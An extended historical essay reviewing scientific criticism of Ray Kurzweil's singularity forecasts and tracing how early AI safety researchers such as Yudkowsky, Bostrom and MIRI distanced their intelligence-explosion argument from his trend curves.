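Modis disagreed with Kurzweil about milestones and also said that Kurzweil was not doing science. In 2005 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked Modis and four other members of its editorial board to review *The Singularity Is Near*. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis accused Kurzweil and the singularitarians of "some sort of para-science". He repeated the accusation in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), this time using the word "pseudo-science".

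Modis judged Kurzweil by the practices of working scientists, who he said rely on natural laws, define their terms, check their data and estimate the uncertainties. Other critics complained that no evidence could count against Kurzweil's predictions, which meant they failed falsifiability, the philosopher Karl Popper's test for telling science from pseudo-science. Some said that Kurzweil described a future without giving a mechanism that would produce it. Many thought he was wrong, usually about the date, without addressing whether his work was science.

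The complaint about data was well founded. One of the milestone lists Kurzweil took from Modis came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class. Kurzweil reached fifteen "independent" sources by counting Modis's average of thirteen other lists as another source. Modis also objected to the R² values printed beside Kurzweil's curves. A steep straight line and a nearly flat one are perfectly correlated, so a high R² doesn't show that a curve fits.

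Modis was a questionable judge, though. The BBC science programme *Horizon* had found his own papers on the subject "too speculative", and he admitted he got fed up and stopped reading Kurzweil's 650-page book around page 150.

### Natural limits and the internet ceiling

Modis's main argument was that every exponential in nature turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil agreed that his curves would level off eventually, so the two men disagreed about how high the curves would rise first. Kurzweil expected them to level off only after the singularity, too late to matter.

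To estimate the ceiling on growth, Modis borrowed Kurzweil's idea of a "knee", the point where growth starts to look explosive. He knew that an exponential has no knee, so he redefined it as the time when growth begins to affect society seriously. He marked that time on three S-curves. By his estimate, American oil production had reached 7% of its ceiling at the knee, world population 8% and the number of transistors per chip about 12.5%. If the pattern held generally, growth could continue to at most 14 times its level at the knee. In 2006 he had allowed a factor of nearly 100. Even with that larger factor, he put the ultimate limit on computers at around 10²⁵ operations a second, while Kurzweil expected 10⁵⁰.

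Three cases are not many, and Modis chose the knee by eye. His transistor ceiling was itself a forecast, based on Gordon Moore's expectation of three more generations of chips, which could bring at most an eightfold increase. The last chip on his chart, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M1 Max, a laptop chip from 2021 that also handles graphics, had 57 billion, about 18 times as many.

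Modis's population forecasts show how little an S-curve fit can reveal about where growth will level off. He got a maximum of 9 billion people from twentieth-century data, but 1,750 billion by 2700 from data at 50-year intervals since the time of Christ. He published both figures and put the uncertainty on the larger one at up to 75%, but the two differ by a factor of nearly 200.

The internet provided a quicker test. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) declared the boom years over, with 68% of Americans, 45% of Europeans and 8% of everyone else online. He expected no significant growth in the rest of the world for a couple of decades. Growth did slow that year. Ipsos' *Internet Adoption Slowing*, based on interviews in twelve large markets, reported that the online population grew by 5% in 2005, down from 20% in 2004.

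In his 2012 chapter, Modis estimated that 18% of people outside the United States and the European Union were online, more than double his earlier figure. He set ceilings of 72% for the United States, just over 67% for the European Union and 33% for the rest of the world, which he expected it to reach in ten years. By 2022 about two-thirds of the world was online. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, now puts the share at 76%, or 6.3 billion people (ITU, 2026). Even if that included every American and every EU citizen, about 73% of everyone else would be online. *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (Wang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gives the ITU's figure for low-income countries as 32%, just below the ceiling Modis set for everyone outside the United States and the European Union.

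Cheap smartphones did much to raise the ceiling on internet use, as one would expect from Kurzweil's theory of successive S-curves. Modis, who had also studied such successions, replied in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) that periods of slow growth separate the curves. In a 2012 chapter, he added that a larger S-curve encloses the small ones and eventually flattens too. He expected about a decade of slow growth in internet use before the next curve began, but that slowdown didn't happen.

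S-curves sometimes forecast well. Modis used data up to 1988 to predict that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of American deaths, and it did so in the mid-1990s.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves did not accuse Kurzweil of pseudo-science. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, accepted that a singularity "might one day occur" and argued that it would take a very long time. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their reasoning in steps:

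1. Human-level AI requires software as well as hardware.
2. The software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain well enough by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science.

Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow because of what they called the "complexity brake". They argued that as scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each step takes longer. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrasted the computer, with its billions of identical transistors, with the brain, where evolution has shaped every structure for a particular task.

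Kurzweil (2011) replied within a week in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only the 2001 essay. He also thought Allen and Greaves had greatly overestimated how much there was to understand about the brain. With repetitions removed, the human genome takes up about 50 million bytes, and he attributed about half of that to the brain. This is far too little to specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must reuse a modest number of patterns.

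P. Z. Myers had attacked this argument a year earlier, objecting that a genome is not a plan of the brain because the brain's structure emerges as cells interact during development. Kurzweil replied that he was using the genome only to measure how much design information the brain contains and did not propose to work out the brain from it. That is a fair clarification, but a short description can still be very hard to decipher. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, was not persuaded and wrote of Kurzweil's "hocus-pocus". To Myers, it didn't matter whether Kurzweil had promised to reverse-engineer the brain in one decade or two, because Kurzweil gave no mechanism to justify any date, only a "vague mantra" of exponential growth.

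Others thought the argument about understanding was beside the point. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen had pointed out, as an example, that AI could not then infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, guessed that human-level AI would not be far off once AI could do this, and said that Allen focused too much on copying people.

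The commenter was right about the method. Engineers built language models that can make such inferences without first explaining or scanning a brain. Allen and Greaves themselves had listed this approach, building something from scratch, as their third option, and slow progress in neuroscience does little to hold it back.

A version of the brake could still apply to AI research. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself, because the square root of 2 is 1.41. That successor could manage only a further 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking, with the total approaching a doubling of the first AI's intelligence.

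This result depends heavily on the square. If difficulty grows as intelligence to the power p, the successive gains are factors of 2^(1/p), 2^(1/p²) and so on, and together they multiply to

2^(1/(p − 1))

| p | Total gain over the first AI |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 4 times |
| 1.1 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or less | no limit |

Nobody had measured p. Naam's calculation also leaves out the help an AI would get from more chips or more copies of itself. Like Good's intelligence explosion, the complexity brake describes a direction but not a speed.

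### Huebner's count of inventions

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, quantified a slowdown in innovation. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took about 7,200 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each decade by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873 and then fell. American patents per head also declined after peaking early in the twentieth century. Huebner fitted a curve with a ceiling and calculated that technology had already reached 85% of its economic limit, and he expected it to reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

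Much of the decline comes from dividing by world population, which more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005. Even four times as many inventions in 2005 as in 1873 would therefore count as a decline. Most of the additional people lived in countries with few laboratories, so the per-person figure is a poor measure of how hard invention had become. It is still relevant to the theory, used by both Kurzweil's critics and his admirers, that more minds bring faster progress.

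Kurzweil dismissed Huebner's list of events as arbitrary. He had a point, but he had built his own milestone charts from similar lists. The futurist John Smart objected that much innovation now takes place inside machines and large technical systems, where historians do not notice it. Patent counts are flawed too, because they change with the law and with companies' habits, and they give trivial patents the same weight as important ones. Nobody could check Huebner's forecast that the world would reach 90% of the "economic limit of technology" by 2018, because there is no independent way to measure that limit. His forecast therefore does worse on Popper's test of falsifiability than Kurzweil's forecast of computer prices.

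### Predictions with loopholes

In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, wrote that most of Kurzweil's predictions had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". For example, Kurzweil told a conference in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010 and that devices would write images directly onto the retina. This was wrong if taken literally, but if it meant only that phones and other small devices would do a computer's work, it had already come true when he said it, since BlackBerry and Treo smartphones went on sale in 2002.

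He also thought Kurzweil's clearest successes were less original than admirers supposed. In 1990, Kurzweil had predicted that people would use portable computers to reach libraries and information services around the world. But by 1987 the French government had already given telephone subscribers almost three million Minitel terminals, which they used to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

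Michael Anissimov, a blogger who seemed to admire Kurzweil, listed seven of his predictions for 2009 that appeared to have failed. Kurzweil defended them in ways that did not fit together. He said that three-dimensional chips were indeed common, although a 2008 market survey expected them to take only a quarter of the memory market by 2015 and about 6% of the rest. When it came to displays built into eyeglasses, he pointed out that he had never said they would be common. Rennie noticed that Kurzweil complained of "myopic" readings while relying on the exact words when they helped him. (Kurzweil objected to Rennie's article too, and made much of the word "foolproof", which an editor had inserted by mistake.)

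Kurzweil graded his own predictions generously. In his reply to Anissimov, he counted 108 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a combined 94%. Later in 2010, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he counted 147 predictions and rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, for a combined 86%.

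Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the same forecasts. In *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013), he divided them into 172 statements, and the volunteers rated about 42% true or weakly true. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with just over 100 predictions for 2019. The graders rated about a quarter true or weakly true and more than half plainly false.

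These percentages are inexact because people disagreed even on how many predictions there were. They also do not show how well Kurzweil did compared with other forecasters, because a prediction that phones will get smaller counts as much as one that cars will drive themselves. Still, predictions that outsiders can mark false more than half the time are falsifiable. Rennie's criticism applies better to Kurzweil's defence of his record than to the record itself, and least to the computing formula, which gave a number for every year and was wrong by a factor of hundreds.

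### Faith in place of evidence

Some critics compared belief in the singularity with religion. The most careful version came from Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello in *Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012). A fideist holds a belief on faith, without claiming to have reasons for it. They classed the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, as momentous, unseen and remote in time. They looked for a sound argument for believing in it, from pure reasoning or from evidence, and found none. They concluded that believers had no adequate grounds, but not that the singularity would never happen. They said that even many religious thinkers regard fideism as wishful thinking, and they doubted that it deserved a hearing in science and engineering.

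In *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot concentrated on the promise that people might live forever as software. More dismissive critics spoke of the "rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. A character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* used a version of the phrase, and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross later made it the title of a comic novel.

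These critics could draw on many of Kurzweil's own statements. He described the singularity as humanity's destiny and expected intelligence to spread from Earth until it saturated the universe. Fisher and Severini recall that when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered "Not yet". In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess applied Popper's standard to Kurzweil's story of a universe moving towards a goal. He called it "neither verifiable nor falsifiable", because a person would have to stand outside history to check it.

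The religious comparison fits that story well, but it is much weaker against a forecast of computer prices, or against Vinge's argument that competing governments would not stop building dangerous machines. People can hope for something in a religious spirit and still be right that it is coming. Bringsjord and his co-authors avoid this difficulty by addressing the evidence rather than the believers' psychology, but their argument therefore has to be made again whenever someone offers new evidence.

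### From a curve to a law

In 2011 the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who has written at length about how to tell science from pseudo-science, published a post on his blog *Rationally Speaking* titled "Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity: visionary genius or pseudoscientific crank?" He objected to treating the continuation of a trend as a law.

Bess argued that such a law would lead to absurd results. Kurzweil had said that the progress of the whole twentieth century would have taken only 20 years at the pace of 2000, and that the world would next make that much progress in 14 years and then in seven. Bess kept halving the interval and found that after fifteen steps, about 27 years on, a century's worth of change would take eight hours.

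The arithmetic is right, but it does not follow from Kurzweil's rule. Intervals that keep halving produce a hyperbola, which Kurzweil had rejected. If the pace of progress doubles every ten years, as he claimed, the intervals shrink more and more slowly, and the fifteenth lasts about eleven months. That may be just as unbelievable, but a critic who confuses the two curves has not refuted Kurzweil's.

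Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was more careful in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), which began with two quibbles. The first is that exponential growth never becomes infinite, so it contains no mathematical singularity. Kurzweil had already answered this in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), explaining that he had in mind the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, rather than a point of infinity. Walsh's more damaging quibble is that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it.

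Walsh then gave six reasons to doubt that machines would improve themselves at a runaway pace:

- Faster thinking is not better thinking. Walsh adapted Vinge's own example of the speeded-up dog, which would still be unlikely to play chess.
- Human intelligence is not an obvious tipping point. Supposing that people are clever enough to start the process assumes what the argument has to prove.
- Being good at a task is different from being good at improving oneself. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but people had done the work of improving the networks.
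- Returns may diminish, so that a machine keeps improving without ever getting much better, a possibility that Good's argument also left open.
- Intelligence may have limits, either from physics or from the way complex systems behave.
- Some problems outrun any computer. If a problem takes twice as many steps for each item added to it, a computer that doubles in speed every year can handle only one more item each year.

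Walsh considered the third reason among the strongest. It was accurate about the systems of 2016, but it did not show that machines could never do such work. As he conceded, his last reason also allows for a good deal of progress, because programs often find good answers to problems they cannot solve perfectly.

Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, about when Kurzweil expected the singularity, and thought society should start planning, but he doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow. Scott Aaronson likewise wrote, in *The Singularity Is Far*, that he shared Kurzweil's ethical sense but not his technological optimism. Neither was accusing anyone of pseudo-science. Aaronson later judged that the singularity had started.

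In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, used the term "exponentialism" for many forecasters' mistaken assumption that exponential growth will continue. He gave the example of the iPod, which for about $400 came with 10 gigabytes of storage in 2002 and 160 in 2007. If that growth had continued with a doubling every year, the 2017 model would have had about 160,000 gigabytes. The top iPhone that year had 256 and cost far more than $400. Brooks explained that exponential growth can end because it reaches a physical limit or because nobody has an economic reason to continue it.

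By then, $400 bought a hard disk that held several thousand gigabytes. Storage had kept getting cheaper, though more slowly than the iPod trend implied, but people no longer wanted to carry it in their pockets. The example shows that a forecaster has to know what keeps a trend going, not that exponential forecasts usually fail.

Brooks applied the same reasoning to AI. He called the sudden jump in performance from deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, an isolated event that had been 30 years in the making. He allowed that others might follow but saw no law for predicting when. His caution was reasonable in 2017, although later progress was much faster and steadier than "isolated" suggests.

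Brooks also came close to calling the singularity pseudo-science. He warned that when people imagine a technology far beyond anything they understand, they no longer know its limits, and nothing they say about it can be refuted. He called such arguments faith-based, not scientific. He was criticizing claims about what superhuman machines could do. The dates Kurzweil had attached to those claims could still be tested.

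### The fight over legitimacy

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who led the Sapience Project, a small London think tank, believed that the ridicule had spread too far. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) observed that scientists often disagree in public, but that critics of AI concerns gave the less usual impression that experts disagreed about whether the subject mattered at all. Eden wrote that this "delegitimises the debate", and cited an American think tank that had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites".

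Eden had been trying to organise a more useful debate since 2009, when he began holding conference sessions on the singularity. He found that critics had made many valid points, but it was often unclear which claims they were attacking. Writers used the term for either a sudden event or a period of decades, and had in mind either machines or people with enhanced brains.

Eden and three co-editors invited prominent people on opposing sides to write for *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), and printed short rebuttals from known critics after the essays. The book includes an essay on fideism and a chapter by Modis that uses the word "pseudo-science". Vinge and Kurzweil wrote the replies to Modis.

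Eden concluded from this work that serious accounts of the singularity combine three claims: progress accelerates, machines or people become superintelligent, and history breaks with what came before. A person can accept some of these and reject others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, another contributor, accepted the first two but saw no break, since on a cosmic scale the new minds would matter no more than earlier increases in complexity. Eden also separated the prospect of superintelligent AI, which writers usually present as a danger, from Kurzweil's vision of enhanced people, which they usually present as a blessing. Journalists confused the two, and critics often attacked film plots about robot uprisings, which most of the serious authors had explicitly rejected.

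This is a good answer to mockery, because a joke about the rapture does not show that people could control a superhuman machine, but it is a poor answer to Modis's complaint about data. Eden acknowledged that some versions of the singularity were implausible or incoherent. But he also wrote that historical analysis of paradigm shifts suggested accelerating progress, and he offered Sagan's Cosmic Calendar as an example, even though its spacing depends heavily on the units used.

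## How early AI safety researchers separated their case from Kurzweil's, 1996 to 2016

For about a decade before Eden, researchers who feared advanced AI had been separating the danger of superintelligent machines from Kurzweil's hopes for enhanced people. They needed the distinction more than Eden did, because their own movement had begun with a curve of computing speed.

### A shared starting point

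Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist who later became the best-known advocate of the view that AI could kill everyone, wrote his essay on the singularity in 1996, when he was 17. He kept revising it, and *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* dates from May 2001. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quoted the opening as it stood that October. Yudkowsky started from computing speed doubling every two years and asked what would happen once AIs did the research. If each doubling takes two years of work, and the AIs run on the computers they are improving, then each doubling takes two years of the AIs' subjective time. Their speed doubles two years after they match people, then again after one more year, then after six months, then after three.

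These intervals add up to four years. If t is the number of years since AIs matched people, and s is their speed compared with a person's, then at each doubling

s = 4 / (4 − t)

which is the same kind of hyperbola as von Foerster's. For a date, Yudkowsky compared the trend with an estimate of the brain's processing power, as Moravec and Kurzweil did, and got 2021. He added that he would personally like to do it sooner.

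The four-year limit assumes that only research takes time. If each generation of chips also needed six months in a factory, however fast its designers think, the doublings would settle to one every six months and computer speed would never become infinite. After ten years, computers would be about 4,000 times as fast, which is still far more than the 32-fold gain from doubling every two years.

Some of Yudkowsky's fellow enthusiasts rejected even the doubling trend he started from. On the mailing list of the Extropians, a group devoted to radical technological progress, Leitl (1996) replied to him, "Not true. We're in the saturation zone already." He pointed out that memory was hardly getting faster. He expected one jump from machines with many processors, then a wait for nanotechnology. But by Moravec's figures, computing power per dollar was improving faster in those years than ever before.

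Yudkowsky's early forecasts were no more accurate than most. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a partly invented dialogue from 2021, he quotes his 1999 forecast that a self-improving AI would most realistically take off in 2020, after a nanotechnology war before 2015. He writes that he was "plainly and simply wrong", and that he prefers this to hiding the same bad reasoning behind a wide range of dates.

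In 2000 Yudkowsky and two internet entrepreneurs founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to bring about self-improving AI as soon as possible. Yudkowsky then came to believe that such an AI would be dangerous unless its designers gave it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. It held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Kurzweil spoke at the first one, at Stanford University, so audiences heard his case and the institute's at the same event, both under the name "singularity".

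### The three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing different ideas together into "Singularity paste". He sorted the ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date AI fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
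| Event horizon | Minds smarter than people will make the future stranger than most science fiction | People cannot predict anything about that future | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve on human intelligence can use it to improve themselves further | The gains multiply until they produce superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

The schools' core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argued that their strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that people can predict what such minds will do, which the event-horizon school denies. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over the research, which the intelligence-explosion school denies.

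An intelligence explosion does not require accelerating change. If computers had stopped getting cheaper in 2007, and a programmer later wrote a program that was better than people at writing such programs, Good's argument would still apply. Technology could also speed up for centuries without anyone building a machine that can do research.

Yudkowsky compared the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in total and the process dies out. If it is above 1, the process continues until an outside limit, such as the limits of physics, stops it. Charts of computer prices do not measure this average. The speed of the explosion also depends on how long each improvement takes, which Yudkowsky expected to be short because transistors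 work much faster than neurons.

The safety argument also conflicts with the event-horizon school, which holds that people cannot predict anything about a superhuman machine. If that were true, they could not predict that the machine would be dangerous. But it may be possible to predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it, just as a weak chess player who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still guess that it will win.

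Yudkowsky had questioned Kurzweil about Moore's law in person. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* describes a talk in about 2004 at which Kurzweil forecast human-equivalent AI, followed by decades more of Moore's law at the same pace. Yudkowsky asked why AIs that thought thousands of times faster than people would not speed up the trend. Kurzweil replied that their faster research was what would keep it going at that pace. Yudkowsky privately thought this a "bizarre worship of graphs", because human thinking had produced the trend and would no longer be driving it.

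Kurzweil's answer is coherent, but Moore's law would keep its pace only if each doubling happened to require twice as much research as the one before, so that researchers who think twice as fast would take just as long. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors later estimated, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), that keeping chip density doubling every two years required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over some twenty doublings, that is about 15% more research each time, well short of the 100% increase that Kurzweil's answer needs. At that rate, with AIs doing all the research, Yudkowsky's intervals become 2 years, 1.15 years, 0.66 years and so on, and still add up to less than five years. The evidence therefore favours Yudkowsky if thinking is the limit on chip progress, though a fixed wait for factories would restore a steady exponential,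 at a faster pace than the old one.

The intelligence-explosion school gradually became the institute's main account of the singularity. *FAI FAQ draft*, written for a guide to "friendly" AI (AI that its designers have made safe and benevolent), listed Yudkowsky's three meanings in reverse order, with the intelligence explosion first and accelerating change last. In the 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky distinguished the thesis of an intelligence explosion from that of a general speed-up of technology. He looked for evidence in the evolution of the human brain, asking how much extra ability a given amount of natural selection had produced, and called the size of such returns an open problem.

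### Criticism from inside the community

Some readers with similar worries liked Kurzweil's method. A 2005 review on the Bayesian Investor Blog said he made a good case that extrapolating trends such as Moore's law works better than most other forecasting methods. The reviewer was less impressed by his attempts to support the trends with particular research results.

The LessWrong post *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* says "one gets the sense that Kurzweil has cherry-picked his examples", because he left out plenty of technologies that had broken his law of accelerating returns. The reviewer also objected that Kurzweil offered detailed stories as predictions, and thought fewer of his predictions would have been false if he had predicted general kinds of change and used the stories as illustrations. The reviewer still found Kurzweil's picture of the future closer to the truth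 than most people's.

When a commenter asked for three examples of technologies that had not followed the law, others supplied about ten, including nuclear power, transport, drug discovery, skyscraper construction and the clock speed of computer chips. Some are weaker than they look. Clock speed had stalled, but chips kept improving in other ways, and Kurzweil's claim was about computation per dollar. Cars had not become much faster, but deaths per mile driven had fallen a great deal. Still, a law that covers all technology must explain the cases where progress stopped, and a book of rising charts does not explain them.

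The sharpest exchange was about solar power. Kurzweil had said in 2011 that solar output was doubling every two years and would meet all the world's energy needs in about 16 years. One commenter objected that Kurzweil's theory was about how much a dollar buys, but he was plotting total solar power, which also rises when people buy more panels. The full cost of a solar installation had only halved in about twelve years, and land and labour would not shrink as transistors had. Another commenter answered that even this slower trend would make solar cheap compared with its rivals by Kurzweil's date. Panel prices then fell by roughly 90% in the 2010s, much faster than the slower trend. Although the trend was real, Kurzweil's forecast was badly wrong. By the think tank Ember's count, solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and a smaller share of its energy, three years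 before his date.

The reviewer also doubted that Kurzweil had helped the cause. Kurzweil's writings and public persona were among the main reasons the reviewer had ignored the subject for years. A commenter already believed that AI was possible and would matter enormously, but dismissed the singularity after first encountering it in a list of pseudosciences and seeing the quotations from Kurzweil and the exponential graphs. These are two people's recollections on one website, but they show that Kurzweil's charts could put off readers who already accepted most of the conclusion.

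For people worried about safety, the more serious gap in *The Singularity is Near* was its treatment of the dangers of AI. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, praised the book but noted that Kurzweil had described in detail the threats from genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and the defences against them, but had not done the same for AI.

Yudkowsky's fullest objection to the dates came later, in the 2021 dialogue. In his view, when AI arrives depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Only the first has been graphed. He illustrated the problem with a joke law, under which the IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Someone who knew the law to be exact could tell that the danger was growing, but could not date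 the catastrophe without knowing today's minimum IQ.

### A new name and a new vocabulary

In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a teaching organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. Its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) presented the sale as part of a change of direction, under the slogan "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The institute now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers and wanted to spend its money on hiring them.

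The sale agreement also required a new name. MIRI (2013), which announced the change to Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said it was meant to avoid confusion with Singularity University. The announcement said the mission was the same and did not mention any disagreement with Kurzweil. But reputation did affect the choice of the new name, because MIRI's market research had found that researchers could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* wrote that the word "singularity" had pretty much lost its meaning, and that newcomers would no longer start with "weird initial associations".

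In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the safety argument to a wide audience, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom dropped the word "singularity" in favor of "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence". He wrote that people had used "singularity" in too many senses and that it had picked up an aura of techno-utopianism.

Bostrom also changed the evidence for dates. In a 1997 essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he had reasoned much as Moravec did. He estimated that a human-level mind needed between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and that under Moore's law hardware would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. In the 2014 book he relied on surveys that he had carried out with the philosopher Vincent Müller. They asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical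 person, assuming that science continued without serious disruption. The combined median answers were:

- a 10% chance by 2022
- a 50% chance by 2040
- a 90% chance by 2075

Of 549 people invited, 170 replied, and some groups came from conferences that attracted people with a special interest in human-level AI. Bostrom warned readers not to make too much of the results, and thought the experts gave too little probability to late dates. Critics have since argued that such surveys contain hidden singularitarian assumptions. The answers also did not show how the experts had reached their dates, so some may have had Moore's law in mind. Using surveys instead of charts let Bostrom show the uncertainty much more clearly, but the median of 2040 is still only eleven years after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI.

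### What the laboratory founders took from Kurzweil

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, is the clearest case of Kurzweil's influence on the companies that build AI. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Patel, he said he had formed his beliefs about the timing of AI around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took from the book the claims that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades.

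Legg then added his own argument that as computing and data become cheap, algorithms that can use more of both become more valuable, so people have a growing incentive to find them. Finding one makes further computing and data worth more, which brings in more investment. He calculated that in the 2020s researchers should be able to train models on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and he expected this to start making human-level AI possible. In 2011 he published a forecast with a mean of 2028 and a most likely date of 2025, and in 2023 he still gave a 50% chance by 2028.

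The part about data came true, since by 2023 companies were training models on trillions of words and word fragments. Legg's reasoning also avoided the weakest steps in Kurzweil's, because it did not require the growth rate to keep rising, a brain's worth of computing for $1,000, or a scan of the brain to copy. He used the exponential trends to estimate when a certain kind of experiment would become affordable, and he had a reason to think the experiment would work. Yudkowsky, who put more weight on knowledge than on hardware, admitted in the 2021 dialogue that systems such as AlphaGo and GPT-3 had got further than he expected without specialised tinkering.

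Daniela Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek for a 2025 profile that her brother Dario, with whom she co-founded Anthropic, first became interested in AI at college, after reading *The Singularity Is Near*. Her second-hand account does not mention the book's curves. Dario went on to earn a doctorate in biophysics and, according to the same profile, moved into AI after seeing how well neural networks were working around 2012.

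Dario Amodei's first well-known work on safety, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), made no use of dates. He and his colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities described practical ways a learning system can go wrong, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. They thought researchers could study accidents productively without bringing in extreme scenarios. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, jefftk (2017) reports his view that the most valuable safety research also helps with the problems of existing systems. A researcher could accept that view without having an opinion on when machines would surpass people.

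### What they dropped and what they kept

By 2016 the safety argument no longer involved the law of accelerating returns or Kurzweil's milestone charts. Bostrom came closest to this kind of argument when he opened *Superintelligence* with the history of economic growth, which had sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, and considered what another such jump would mean. He then wrote that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously did not need curve-fitting.

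Yudkowsky went further than most in separating his case from Kurzweil's. In a 2016 Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said that nobody could use Moore's law to predict when AI would arrive, because AI was a software problem. He thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, which is the opposite of accelerating change. He also said that nobody had a graph of progress towards the point where AI could improve itself, so nobody could know whether it was near or far away. He had stopped using the word "singularity".

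Others at his institute treated hardware as one clue among several. Luke Muehlhauser, its director, and Anna Salamon wrote a chapter for *Singularity Hypotheses*, the 2012 book that Eden co-edited. They listed better hardware among the factors that could bring AI sooner and an end to Moore's law among those that could delay it. Their other factors included algorithms, data, money and societal collapse.

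They also drew a conclusion from the curve that Kurzweil had not stressed. If hardware keeps improving while the software proves very difficult, then by the time the first program matches a person, computers will be far more powerful than it needs. Muehlhauser and Salamon called this a "computing overhang". If the software comes ten years after the hardware is good enough, and computing per dollar doubles every two years, the same money will run 32 copies instead of one. A slow search for the software would then delay human-level AI but make its arrival more sudden, leaving people less time to correct mistakes.

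## Forecasts from computing power and economic history, 2018 to 2022

### OpenAI's training-compute curve

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, published a rising curve of the computing used to train well-known AI models. It appeared in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a post better known as "AI and Compute". They thought that AI advances through better algorithms, more data and more computing. They chose to plot computing because they thought it was the only one of the three that is easy to count, and they considered it the number most likely to track how powerful the best models were. Amodei used the curve to argue that safety was urgent, two years after co-writing a safety paper that contained no dates.

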